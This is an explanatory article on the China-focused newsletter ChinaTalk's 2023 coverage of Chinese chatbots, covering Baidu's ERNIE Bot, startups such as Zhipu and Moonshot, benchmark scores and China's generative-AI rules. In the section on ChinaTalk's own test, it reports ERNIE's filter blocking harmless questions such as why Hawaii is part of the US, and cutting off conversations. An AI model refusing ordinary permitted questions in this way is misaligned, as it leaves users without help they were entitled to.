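# ChinaTalk on Chinese large language models after ChatGPT, 2023

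## ChinaTalk and China's rush to answer ChatGPT

ChinaTalk is an English-language newsletter and podcast on China and technology, which the analyst Jordan Schneider founded and edits. In 2023 it covered China's response to ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022. Within months, China's largest technology companies were all working on rivals, and investors were putting hundreds of millions of dollars into startups doing the same. ChinaTalk's writers kept returning to three disputed questions: whether the search company Baidu could match ChatGPT with its own chatbot, ERNIE Bot; whether Chinese regulation would hold back the country's models; and how far those models trailed American ones.

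### The newsletter in 2023

2023 was Schneider's first year working on ChinaTalk full time, after six years of running it on nights and weekends. ChinaTalk's *2023 in Review* (2023) reports that he and his contributors published 145 newsletter editions and more than eighty podcast episodes that year, while free subscriptions grew from 20,000 to 30,000. Paid subscriptions still did not cover one full-time salary, so ChinaTalk relied on advertisers and two philanthropic funders, the Andrew Marshall Foundation and Manifund. ChinaTalk now also lists Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, as a past grant giver, without dating the grant. This funding is relevant to anyone reading ChinaTalk's comparisons of Chinese and American models.

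Irene Zhang, who grew up in Beijing and Vancouver, wrote the early posts on Chinese chatbots. Nicholas Welch did most of the editing, working on more than sixty pieces. In the autumn a contributor under the pen name L-Squared joined and soon led the AI coverage, with posts on regulation, open-source models and the gap with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In *Inside China's AI Ecosystem*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she told the host, Nathan Labenz, that she grew up in London and had worked in Beijing for about five years, for Chinese and Western technology companies. Labenz said she stayed anonymous out of caution about her location and job.

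The team translated Chinese commentary, tested products and conducted interviews. Zhang's *Countdown to ERNIE* (2023) and *Baidu's ERNIE* (2023) collected translations of what Chinese commentators wrote just before and just after Baidu's launch. Zhang tried the chatbot herself in *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure* (2023), and L-Squared and Zhang made a longer comparison of Chinese models in *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*. In Schneider's interview *Deep Tech VC On AI, Chips, and US-China Competition* (2023), for example, the investor James Wang discussed the disappointing performance of Chinese AI companies.

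People who build models in China were mostly missing from ChinaTalk's coverage. In a note above a guest essay, Chavez's *The AI Challenge*, Schneider wrote that none of ChinaTalk's outreach had been fruitful, and added in Chinese that its reporting would be incomplete without Chinese researchers and experts. Translation partly filled the gap, but it favours people who write for the public, especially lively writers. Several posts, including Zhang's on ERNIE, are partly paywalled, which limits how much of ChinaTalk's evidence non-subscribers can report or check.

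### What the companies were trying to build

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, language. Training usually has three stages. In the first, the program processes books, websites and other text, predicting each fragment of a word from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuation more likely. Large models have billions of parameters. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions.

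Developers then fine-tune the model, first by training it on example instructions paired with good answers. Next, they have people compare several of its answers to the same prompt, and train it to give the kind of answer people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In lecture slides hosted by Tsinghua University, the computer scientist Tang Jie likened the three stages to reading books, getting an education and learning to fit into society.

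None of this gives the model a separate way to check whether a statement is true. It learns what plausible text looks like, and can still produce it when it lacks the facts. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. L-Squared and Zhang asked one Chinese chatbot about the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed in November 2023 to cooperate on the risks of AI. It replied that the declaration was a policy to protect the work of wartime codebreakers. The error evidently came from Bletchley Park's role as Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War.

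OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, as Zhang noted in *China's ChatGPT Fever* (2023), which gave Chinese companies an unusual opening at home. People could get around this with a foreign phone number and a VPN, software that routes a connection through another country. So many students in Hong Kong did this that the University of Hong Kong temporarily banned ChatGPT from academic work in February 2023. On the mainland, where VPNs were harder to get, most people could not easily use ChatGPT, so a domestic company could attract them without first beating OpenAI. But the company had to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before opening a chatbot to the public.

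### “China's ChatGPT Fever”

Zhang's post of 21 February 2023 described official enthusiasm in Beijing and gloom in the Chinese press. By Zhang's count, the city was home to 29% of China's AI companies. In a white paper of 13 February, the municipal government mentioned ChatGPT by name and promised to support leading companies in creating comparable large models. It also offered AI firms 15,880 public-sector datasets and data from 115 city and district organisations to train their models. The plan did not commit the national government.

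Zhang illustrated the pessimistic view by translating parts of an article by Xiao Fang, a reporter at the business news outlet Jiemian. The article had attracted wide attention in China the week before. Xiao saw two obstacles to a Chinese ChatGPT.

One was poor training text. Xiao blamed internet companies for judging content by how much time it killed and how much revenue it brought in, and gave Baidu and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) as the main examples. Few companies had bothered to put books and literature online. Each platform also kept its content to itself to retain its users, and even template contracts were behind paywalls, so Xiao asked how a Chinese chatbot could learn to help anyone write an email. According to figures the article quoted from a Peking University professor's presentation at a media event, English accounted for 60.4% of the content on the world's top ten million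 websites as of 2021 and Chinese for 1.4%, although the two languages had similar numbers of internet users.

The other obstacle was the way technology firms competed. In Xiao's account, China's mobile internet had grown by finding new uses for existing technology in a country that lacked older services such as credit cards. Once companies had exploited every field, they moved into each other's markets. Tencent went into short video, the video app Douyin into shopping and takeaway, and the map service Amap into taxis. Chinese writers call this involution, competition that grows fiercer without producing progress. Even a company that wanted to do research had to join in, and the graduates it hired from the best universities worked on keeping users on an app.

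The 1.4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It reached readers third-hand, and it describes popular websites, while Xiao himself complained that much Chinese content sat inside closed platforms. A company that owned such a platform might have far more text to train on than the figure suggests. The point about competition has a different weakness, which Schneider noted in a bracketed comment on the translation. Jeff Hammerbacher, an early Facebook employee, had famously made the same complaint about the best minds of his own generation and advertising. If Silicon Valley had the same problem and still produced ChatGPT, that problem can't be the whole explanation.

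“So much for China's 'data advantage'”, Schneider wrote, referring to the once common view that a huge online population would give Chinese AI firms an edge. But he also had a hunch that the quality of discussion in a language would not ultimately determine how good its models were. Another item in the same post gave this some support. On 16 February a notice that Hangzhou would lift its limits on private car use had gone viral among the city's residents, and it turned out that ChatGPT had written it, in flawless local-government Chinese. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written a few days earlier that the company had taught an earlier model to follow instructions almost exclusively in English. The skill had carried over to other languages, he wrote, and OpenAI still did not know why. If skills carry over like that, a Chinese company can use English text to make up for thin Chinese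 text.

*Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reprinted the translated passage on training text, with Schneider's comments, next to a Financial Times report. Ars Technica had carried that report on the same day as Zhang's post. Analysts had told the newspaper much the same thing, saying that Plato, an earlier Baidu chatbot, could not even give the birthday of Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba. Language Log went further than either source and blamed censorship, arguing that Chinese developers would stay short of data because China's national firewall blocked most of the web. But the Financial Times extract on the same page reported that Baidu had trained its ERNIE model partly on English text from Wikipedia and Reddit, two sites that China blocks for ordinary users.

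### Four startups

Xiao had written about the internet giants, but many new companies did a good part of the work of building Chinese LLMs. The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China* counted close to 100 LLM developers in September 2023, including large firms and laboratories. By the end of the year, Chinese developers had released more than 300 large models, according to TechNode's *Meet China's top six AI unicorns* (2025), and the press was calling the competition the “Hundred-Model Battle”. KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage* described the founders as a mix of academics and executives leaving established technology companies.

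**Zhipu** is the oldest of the four main companies here. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor with the three-stage analogy, founded it out of his university laboratory in 2019, well before the rush to answer ChatGPT. In a talk translated by ChinaTalk in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang recalled that the group was doing well internationally in two other branches of AI at the time but put both on hold to work on large models. The chief executive, Zhang Peng, has a doctorate from Tsinghua. The timeline in Tang's *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* runs from an early model, GLM-10B, through GLM-130B, an open model in Chinese and English from 2022, to the chatbot ChatGLM. Judging by the anniversary that Sun (2024) reported, the chatbot came out in mid-March 2023, the same week as ERNIE Bot.

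L-Squared and Zhang put Zhipu's total fundraising since 2019 at over 3 billion RMB (about $410 million). Most of that came in 2023, when Zhipu raised 2.5 billion RMB, according to Caixin's *Alibaba and Tencent Join $340 Million Funding for AI Startup Zhipu* (2023). Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in 2026, and its market value passed HK$1 trillion that June, as Feng reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026). The shares later fell steeply.

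**Moonshot** also came out of Tsinghua. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, was an assistant professor there and had studied under Tang as an undergraduate, so two of China's best-funded LLM startups trace back to the same teacher. Yang founded the company in April 2023, and by November it had reportedly raised nearly 2 billion RMB (about $270 million). L-Squared and Zhang rated its first product, the chatbot Kimi, the best of the three Chinese models they tested. From 16 November, anyone could use Kimi without applying for access. In October 2026 Moonshot was valued at about $50 billion and was preparing to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026).

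Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search engine Sogou, belonged to the other group, the executives. TMTPost reported in *Sogou Founder Wang Xiaochuan Aims to Create China's OpenAI* that he announced **Baichuan** on 10 April 2023 with Ru Liyun, Sogou's former chief operating officer, and that the company had $50 million, mostly from Wang and his friends in the industry. According to TechNode's *Sogou founder joins ChatGPT race with new AI venture* (2023), Wang said that a model with 50 billion parameters was already in training and promised China's best large model by the end of the year.

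Baichuan's first release, in June, was the much smaller baichuan-7B, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters. Two months is quick even for a model that size, but TechNode's *Sogou founder unveils open source LLM in AI venture* (2023) partly explains the speed, citing an employee who said that training had begun while the team was still at Sogou. In October the company raised another $300 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion, as Maginative reported in *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI Startup Zhipu*. By 2026 Baichuan had largely stopped competing in general-purpose models to concentrate on medical ones.

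**MiniMax**, like Zhipu, was older than ChatGPT. Yan Junjie, a former vice president of the image-recognition company SenseTime, co-founded it in late 2021, and its first language models were called abab. Its 2023 fundraising is harder to establish than that of the other three. OODAloop's *Four start-ups lead China's race to match OpenAI's ChatGPT*, a summary of a 2024 Financial Times report, valued MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot and a fourth startup, 01.AI, at between $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion each, but cautioned that many startups had not disclosed all their rounds. MiniMax now trades in Hong Kong too, and 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026) treats it and Zhipu as the two leading large-model stocks there.

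Much of the money behind these companies came from the firms that Xiao had blamed for the problem. Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi backed both Zhipu and Baichuan. L-Squared told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that Alibaba had invested in at least five LLM startups, likely because there was no clear front runner and because the startups would probably rent computing power from Alibaba's cloud business. She also reported a complaint within the Chinese industry that too many companies were building basic models, which wasted scarce chips. This complaint resembles Xiao's account of involution, but it concerns models rather than apps.

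ChinaTalk's coverage of the four startups in 2023 was thin. L-Squared and Zhang briefly profiled Zhipu and Moonshot and tested both companies' chatbots. They mentioned MiniMax only once, for beating GPT-3.5 in a July ranking, and Baichuan not at all. This was because they chose the three highest-ranked models on a Chinese leaderboard that were open to ordinary users and worked in both Chinese and English. Readers therefore learned a good deal about how Kimi summarised a transcript but very little about who funded the startups or what the investors expected in return. Baidu, a well-known listed company that had announced its launch date in advance, got far more attention.

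## Could Baidu's ERNIE Bot match ChatGPT?

On 14 March 2023, two days before Baidu was due to unveil ERNIE Bot, Zhang published translated excerpts from Chinese media for and against the chatbot. The public had not seen it yet, so both sides argued from what they knew of Baidu. The company needed a success because its valuation had shrunk and executives had been leaving. On 9 March the Wall Street Journal had reported that employees were deeply uneasy about the rush, and that some were selling their shares.

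### The case for Baidu

Supporters first pointed to Baidu's long record in AI. According to Daily Financial News, the company set up a department for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, in 2010. It released the first ERNIE model in 2019 and took first place on GLUE, a well-known set of English language tests. In 2021 it released PLATO-XL, a model for conversation in Chinese and English, which the newspaper ranked above rivals from Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

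This record was less relevant than it sounded. GLUE consists of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and a model can do well on these without being able to write an essay or hold a conversation. PLATO-XL was closer to a chatbot, but it belonged to the Plato line that analysts had mocked for not knowing Jack Ma's birthday.

Bai Yang, an analyst at the investment bank China International Capital Corporation, argued that Baidu led in computing power, algorithms and data, which he considered everything AI needs. The Shanghai news outlet The Paper reported that Baidu had tens of thousands of its own Kunlun AI chips in use and a data centre in Yangquan designed for 240,000 servers. Its search engine had also given it a huge store of text and a record of what Chinese users wanted to know. These figures don't show how much computing power Baidu used for ERNIE Bot, but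 they make it unlikely that the company lacked the resources.

Other supporters thought ERNIE would suit China better than ChatGPT did. The technology site Huxiu thought ERNIE had an advantage in compliance, because OpenAI offered no official service in China and ChatGPT's answers might include what Huxiu called anti-China tendencies. Huxiu also expected ERNIE to handle Chinese better, because Baidu had chosen its model and training data with the language in mind. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, had told investors much the same.

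Schneider added a sceptical note to the translation. ChatGPT was already “really, really good at Chinese”, he wrote, although OpenAI had done very little of its human-feedback training in Mandarin. If so, being built for Chinese would not by itself put ERNIE ahead. This did not affect the compliance argument, which does not depend on quality.

### Boss Fei and the patriotic cat

“Boss Fei”, who ran a popular account on the messaging app WeChat, disagreed. “ERNIE is going to be an idiot,” he wrote. His main evidence was Wenxin Yige, an image generator that Baidu had built on its ERNIE models. In early February someone asked it to draw “a patriotic cat”, and it drew a cat in front of an American flag. Boss Fei concluded that flawed training data had led the model to link patriotism with the United States by default. Baidu responded by banning “patriotism”, “patriotic cat” and related words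 from prompts, which stopped the embarrassing pictures without changing the model.

He also thought Baidu had trained its models mainly for drawing and had switched to conversation only after ChatGPT took off. That would explain why the publicity began in February but the launch did not come until mid-March. In the meantime, he supposed, staff were working "996 and 007", Chinese slang for working 9am to 9pm six days a week and for being on duty around the clock. He could not believe Baidu had secretly had something better than ChatGPT all along, because it could never have resisted the money and attention.

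The cat picture is weak evidence about a chatbot, because it came from a different product and shows only that the model had made a bad association. The argument about secrecy is better and doesn't depend on the picture, but it only rules out that Baidu was already ahead and leaves open how fast the company could catch up. Boss Fei himself thought a rushed launch made commercial sense. Citing Yiran Chen, a Duke University professor, he wrote that Chinese internet companies were good at making money from technology, and that even a poor chatbot would put Baidu ahead of domestic rivals that had none.

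### The launch

ERNIE stands for “enhanced representation through knowledge integration”. The chatbot's Chinese name is Wenxin Yiyan, and Li said it would serve the Chinese market first, as reported in Caixin's *Baidu Launches Challenger to ChatGPT in Global AI Race* (2023). At the launch event in Beijing, he used slides and prerecorded material to show it naming a company, writing a 600-word business newsletter, explaining an economic theory and composing a poem from a Chinese idiom. One fund manager complained that the presentation was “all just PowerPoints”.

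Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% during the day and closed 6.4% lower, which wiped out about $3 billion of market value, according to *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023). ChinaTalk instead reported that the price dipped nearly 6.4% during the livestream. The fall reflected investors' disappointment more than the product's quality, as hardly any of them had used it. Their hopes had been high, and the shares had jumped almost 15% in February on news of the coming chatbot.

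Li's own claims that day were hard to reconcile. He said that ERNIE Bot was close to ChatGPT “or even ChatGPT-4”, meaning GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. But he also said that the bot was not perfect yet and that Baidu was launching it “because the market demands it”.

Few people could check either statement. Zhang reported on 17 March that Baidu had given access codes to only 650 business partners. Everyone else had to join a waiting list, which grew to more than 1.2 million people, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Digital Education* (2023), a review of chatbots for teaching.

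### Chickens, rabbits and an idiot

Zhang therefore translated tests by Chinese writers who had gained access to ERNIE. AI Era, a Beijing analytics firm, gave it a version of an old Chinese arithmetic puzzle. A cage holds chickens and rabbits, with 10 heads and 18 legs in total. How many of each are there?

With *c* chickens and *r* rabbits, 10 heads means *c* + *r* = 10 and 18 legs means 2*c* + 4*r* = 18. Solving these gives 11 chickens and minus 1 rabbit, so the question has no answer. The leg count is too low, since 10 animals with at least two legs each must have at least 20. ERNIE replied that the maths seemed wrong and asked whether this was the right question.

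ChinaTalk's editor thought this reply might be “quite remarkable”, because ChatGPT often insisted on answering unsolvable problems. It was a good reply, but one prompt is little evidence. A model that objected to every puzzle about chickens would also have passed, so a proper test would mix solvable and unsolvable puzzles. Baidu may also have prepared for this kind of question. BestHub's *How Baidu’s Ernie Bot Stacks Up Against GPT‑4*, a weak source, says the company's own demonstration included a chickens-and-rabbits problem.

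Wu Xiaobo, a management professor at Zhejiang University, used a WeChat bot to ask ERNIE why the city of Yiwu can predict American presidential elections. ERNIE correctly described Yiwu as home to the world's biggest market for small commodities, then said local businesspeople had set up data teams to analyse world politics. ChinaTalk took this as a sign of decent logic. The answer was fluent, but it missed the simpler explanation usually given in China, which is that Yiwu's factories make campaign flags and hats, so their orders give a hint of which candidate has the keener supporters.

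In another test, a user told ERNIE to repeat everything he said, and ERNIE agreed. But when he wrote “I am an idiot”, ERNIE failed to follow the instruction and instead consoled him at length and suggested that he consider seeing a therapist. ChinaTalk joked that ERNIE's safety training must have included a lot of “positive energy”, a favourite phrase of Chinese officials.

### ChinaTalk tries it out

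Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, apparently after winning regulatory approval. Li said that wide use would bring “massive” feedback and speed up improvement. Investors were happier this time, and Baidu's shares rose 3.2% that day, according to *China*, a report by the German broadcaster DW. Zhang published ChinaTalk's own test on 5 September.

ERNIE avoided certain subjects in two ways. If a conversation came too close to a sensitive topic, the typing box vanished and the user had to start again. This happened when Zhang asked for help with a letter to the American president expressing her interest in politics. ERNIE blocked other questions outright. When asked “Should Taiwan be independent” or “Why is Hawaii a part of the US?”, it suggested trying something different. Zhang called the Hawaii block bizarre. A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that Baidu was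 screening for types of question about territory, much as it had banned the word “patriotism” from its image tool.

Rewording sometimes worked. When Zhang asked for a letter to Joe Biden with her insights on American society, ERNIE wrote one. The letter praised America's “free and fair electoral system” and then raised concerns about election manipulation.

ERNIE's supporters had promised better Chinese, so Zhang tried a phrase that a machine could easily misread. "Kidney slicing in northern Myanmar" is Chinese internet slang for alleged organ harvesting by criminal gangs there, which have trafficked many Chinese victims. The slang uses a folk word for kidney, *yāozi*, instead of the medical term *shèn*. On its own, the character *yāo* means waist. ERNIE described "cutting the waist" as a cruel local punishment, speculated about its origins in Myanmar's armed conflicts and urged the authorities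 to stop it. It misread the phrase even though it could draw on Baidu's search engine, where the real meaning should have been easy to find.

Zhang also found that ERNIE copied text without naming the source. When asked why Myanmar's junta faced opposition, it gave a few disjointed sentences, one of them a protester's slogan taken word for word from Chinese news reports of 2021, and then ended the conversation. When asked about the right of ethnic minorities to political self-determination, it reproduced a passage from a Chinese government white paper on human rights in 2013, which did not answer the question. Zhang suspected that the safety restrictions made ERNIE fall back on trusted text when a question was risky. She concluded that it gave false information noticeably more often than ChatGPT and that she would not trust it with any research.

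Informal tests like these can show that something happens. One blocked question about Hawaii proves that Baidu's filter could block harmless questions, and one passage matching a white paper proves that ERNIE could copy official text without credit. But the tests are poor evidence of how often these things happen, because testers tend to choose difficult prompts and publish the funniest replies. A chatbot can also answer the same prompt differently the next time, and its developer may replace the model within weeks. To establish that ERNIE's Chinese was worse than ChatGPT's, someone would have to give both the same large set of questions and score the answers by the same rules.

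On *AlignBench* (2023), a set of Chinese-language tasks released in November, ERNIE Bot 3.5 scored 7.60 out of 10 for advanced understanding of Chinese, ahead of GPT-4's 6.93. GPT-4 marked the answers, so favouritism towards its own can't explain ERNIE's lead. But ERNIE scored only 5.03 in mathematics, against GPT-4's 7.56, and 6.14 over all tasks, against 7.53. Its overall score was almost level with that of the older GPT-3.5, at 6.08. Baidu's supporters therefore had a point about Chinese, but Schneider's doubt was also justified, because the advantage was narrow and did not make ERNIE the better assistant.

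### “Not inferior in any respect to GPT-4”

By then Baidu had moved on to ERNIE 4.0. Li introduced it in Beijing on 17 October 2023 and said that it was “not inferior in any respect to GPT-4”. This time he ran a live demonstration, with mathematics problems, questions about buying property and a request for a martial-arts novel. ERNIE Bot had 45 million users, compared with an estimated 180 million for ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). Baidu's shares fell about 1.5%.

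L-Squared and Zhang included the new model in their comparison the next month, but the fullest early check came from the University of Hong Kong's business school. In January 2024, 蒋, 李 and 苗 (2024) reported in *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* how 14 models handled more than 1,700 questions and instructions in Chinese. People with at least a master's degree graded the open-ended answers. The overall score combined three parts, with weights set by averaging the opinions of nine professionals.

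| Model | Language ability (41%) | School and university subjects (32%) | Safety and responsibility (27%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.0 | 80.03 | 73.07 | 68.25 | 74.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.59 | 67.82 | 67.25 | 73.66 |
| GPT-4 | 80.60 | 65.79 | 59.00 | 69.95 |

ERNIE 4.0 came first overall with 74.58, comfortably ahead of GPT-4, the model Li had named, which scored 69.95. About half of that lead came from the safety score, which rewarded models for refusing harmful requests and giving responsible advice. GPT-4 was slightly ahead in language ability and much better at responding to imagined everyday situations (77.93 against 70.43). Li's claim that ERNIE was “not inferior in any respect” was therefore false, though “about as good in Chinese” would have been fair. *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*, the same team's English summary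 by Jiang, Li and Miao, reports that GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released three weeks after Robin Li's speech, had a clear advantage in the English version of the test.

The Hong Kong test also included classic arithmetic problems, such as those about chickens and rabbits. The researchers changed all the numbers so that a model could not recall an answer from its training text. These problems made up half of the reasoning section, on which ERNIE 4.0 and GPT-4 Turbo both scored 80% and GPT-3.5 only 49%. Of the models tested, only ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen could write poems in the strict metrical patterns of the Song dynasty.

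### Baidu's models in 2026

Baidu did not keep its lead at home. In March 2025 it released ERNIE 4.5 and a reasoning model, ERNIE X1. Fortune (2025) called the release an apparent bid to regain momentum against newer rivals like DeepSeek, the Chinese startup whose R1 model had shocked Silicon Valley. Baidu also made its chatbot free earlier than planned. In November 2025, according to VentureBeat, the company again published charts suggesting that it had caught up, this time with GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

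On 15 January 2026, ERNIE 5.0 ranked eighth in the world and first among Chinese models on LMArena, according to The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0*. It was level with GPT-5.1, a slightly older OpenAI model. LMArena ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer, so a company can't influence the result through its name or its choice of tests.

Baidu has also changed its mind about giving models away. Li used to call open-source AI a “wealth trap”, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026), but in November 2026 the company released two versions of ERNIE 5.5 Flash for anyone to download. The model has 280 billion parameters but uses only 14 billion for each token, or fragment of text, which keeps running costs low. The version for coding and office work can take in up to a million tokens at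 once, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

ERNIE models had a reputation in China as the best “liberal arts student”, good with words and feelings, but Baidu trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview heavily on programming. It scored 1,668 points on Code Arena's web development ranking in November, second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones, according to TMTPost's *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview*. Larger models from Alibaba and the startup Moonshot were among those ahead of it.

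## Would China's rules hold its models back?

Zhang's tests showed that censorship made ERNIE Bot less useful for some questions. About two weeks before the bot's launch, Welch and Schneider (2023) had worried more broadly that censorship would slow down Chinese AI as a whole. Their *Foreign Policy* essay, *China’s Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say*, described China's AI ambitions as approaching a “head-on collision” with its censorship. They argued that the Communist Party put control of information ahead of innovation, which “may dramatically hinder” the development and release of LLMs and leave China “a pace behind the West”.

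Rules can delay a chatbot's release without making the model worse, but they can also make the model itself worse, for example if its developer has to throw away good training text. "A pace" could mean a few months or several years.

### The Draft Measures

When the essay appeared, China already had rules for recommendation algorithms and for "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-made or AI-altered media. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert reactions, that officials had written the deep synthesis rules mainly with faked video and audio in mind. After ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) rushed out rules better suited to text, publishing these Draft Measures for comment on 11 April 2023. Zhang (2023) went through them three days later in *China's New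 AI Regulations*.

Article 4 required AI output to reflect the Core Socialist Values, an official list of ideals such as patriotism and harmony. It banned content that incited separatism or subversion, false information, and anything that might disrupt the economic or social order. Zhang thought this differed little from existing internet censorship, and expected the CAC to interpret the values according to political priorities.

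The demands for accuracy were harder to meet. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) required output to be “true and accurate”, and Article 7 made providers ensure that their training data was accurate, objective and diverse. All LLMs hallucinate, and their training text is far too large to check by hand. Zhang concluded that the technology of the time could not fully comply. Helen Toner, then a board member of OpenAI, told DigiChina that Chinese groups would most likely struggle to assemble big enough datasets. But she also thought the rule could conceivably push them to build better filters and so give them an advantage.

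Under Article 17, providers had to describe the sources, scale and quality of their training data when regulators required it. Zhang doubted that Baidu's disclosures so far would satisfy anyone. Robin Li had mentioned a database of 55 trillion facts at the launch of ERNIE Bot, and Baidu had mentioned one of more than 50 million in a 2021 paper on an earlier ERNIE model, but a regulator could not tell from either figure whether the facts were right.

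If a chatbot produced banned content, Article 15 gave the provider three months to prevent a repeat, by retraining the model or by other means. Zhang read this as a grace period that would save the CAC from shutting down too many products. Where no other law set a penalty, Article 20 set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 RMB (about $1,500 to $14,600) for providers that refused to correct a problem or committed a serious violation. These providers could also lose the right to offer the service. Zhang did not find the fines harsh but thought criminal investigations were a real possibility.

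She also doubted that the CAC could enforce all this. China's censorship was effective overall, she wrote, but reactive, manual and sometimes haphazard in its details. It had struggled with the amount of footage people shared during the "white paper" protests of November 2022, and a chatbot can produce new text endlessly. Many Chinese lawyers seemed to share her doubts. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, added that the usual keyword blocking would not work on generative models.

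Police could already punish users under existing law. In May 2023, officers in Gansu province detained a man for using ChatGPT to write slightly different versions of a false story about a train crash. Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*, noted that he faced the old catch-all charge of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". The Draft Measures put most of the burden on companies, which a regulator can control without reading every answer if it can block their chatbots from launching.

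### What changed in the final text

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in July, and they took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft with the final rules.

| Subject | Draft Measures, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: developing or using generative AI products and serving the mainland public | Art. 2: services to the mainland public; organisations that develop or use generative AI without serving the public are exempt |
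| Accuracy | Arts. 4 and 7: output must be true and accurate; providers must ensure that training data is accurate | Arts. 4 and 7: providers must take effective measures to make output and training data more accurate |
| Real-name checks | Art. 9: users must give their real identity | No such requirement; Art. 9 calls for a service agreement with registered users |
| Correcting faults | Art. 15: prevent a repeat within three months | Art. 14: act promptly and report to the authorities |
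| Penalties | Art. 20: fines of 10,000 to 100,000 RMB, suspension or termination of service | Art. 21: no stated fine; suspension of service |

Several analysts saw this as a real relaxation. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* argued that the government wanted its AI industry to develop and had listened to companies. It welcomed the exemption for in-house tools, arguing that treating them like public ones would only have hindered adoption. It also expected the science ministry, which co-signed the final text, to act as a counterweight to the CAC. The law firm Zhong Lun's *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations* likewise found “more tolerance for immature generative AI services”.

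The change on accuracy supports them best. Sun and Zeng described it in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* as a move from judging results to judging conduct. Any hallucination could have put a provider in breach of the draft, but under the final text a provider that had made a serious effort could defend itself.

The other changes were smaller than they look. The China Project called the words "to the public" an important addition, but the draft already contained them, and only the explicit exemption was new. The dropped article on real names had applied the existing Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force. The dropped fine of $14,600 would have worried few large companies, and the penalties in other laws remained. Zhang had seen the three-month deadline as a grace period, while The China Project saw it as a costly duty to retrain models and welcomed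 its removal. The word that replaced it, "promptly", could turn out to be stricter or looser than three months.

The final text also kept the CAC's strongest tool, the requirement for a security assessment and an entry in the CAC's algorithm registry. The draft had applied this requirement to every public service. Article 17 of the final text applied it only to services “with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization”, though how much this narrowed the rule depended on how broadly officials interpreted that phrase.

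### L-Squared's reply

They interpreted it very broadly, according to L-Squared in *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, published that autumn. One law firm had found that a function for posting or commenting could be enough to bring a service under the rule. An employee handling registration for a business-software company in Beijing told her that “the public” could include people using a product at work, so she concluded that business services also had to comply, usually with lighter requirements.

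This was a change of mind for L-Squared, who had written in October 2023, in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, that the rules covered only models open to the public, “as opposed to business users”.

She backed her new reading with the CAC's lists of deep synthesis algorithms registered in June and August 2023. Of the 151 algorithms, 50 were for business customers, with uses such as voice synthesis and customer service. But these companies had registered under the deep synthesis rules, which, as Sun and Zeng noted, apply to both businesses and individuals. The June list also predates the Interim Measures. The lists show that many business products had to go through some registration, but they don't show what “the public” meant in the Interim Measures.

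L-Squared also found that large firms made up 40% of the companies on the lists, more than any other size group. She took this as early evidence that the system favoured companies with big compliance teams, though she called her own analysis shallow. She would need to know how many firms of each size had applied, or at least how many were making such products, to show this. Small firms and startups together made up 44.2% of the companies in her data, according to a later ChinaTalk article, so smaller companies were still getting onto the lists.

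Her reporting on the process itself is stronger. Registration could take two to three months, and one employee was in touch with regulators almost three times a week. Officials were still unclear about what they wanted. Draft Basic Security Requirements, which came out for comment in October, would make the rules stricter in three ways:

- A company could not build its service on a model that had not completed Chinese registration, which ruled out nearly all foreign models.
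- It could not train on information blocked on the Chinese internet. L-Squared mentioned Wikipedia, which Baidu had used to train ERNIE.
- It had to repeat the security assessment and register again after a major upgrade.

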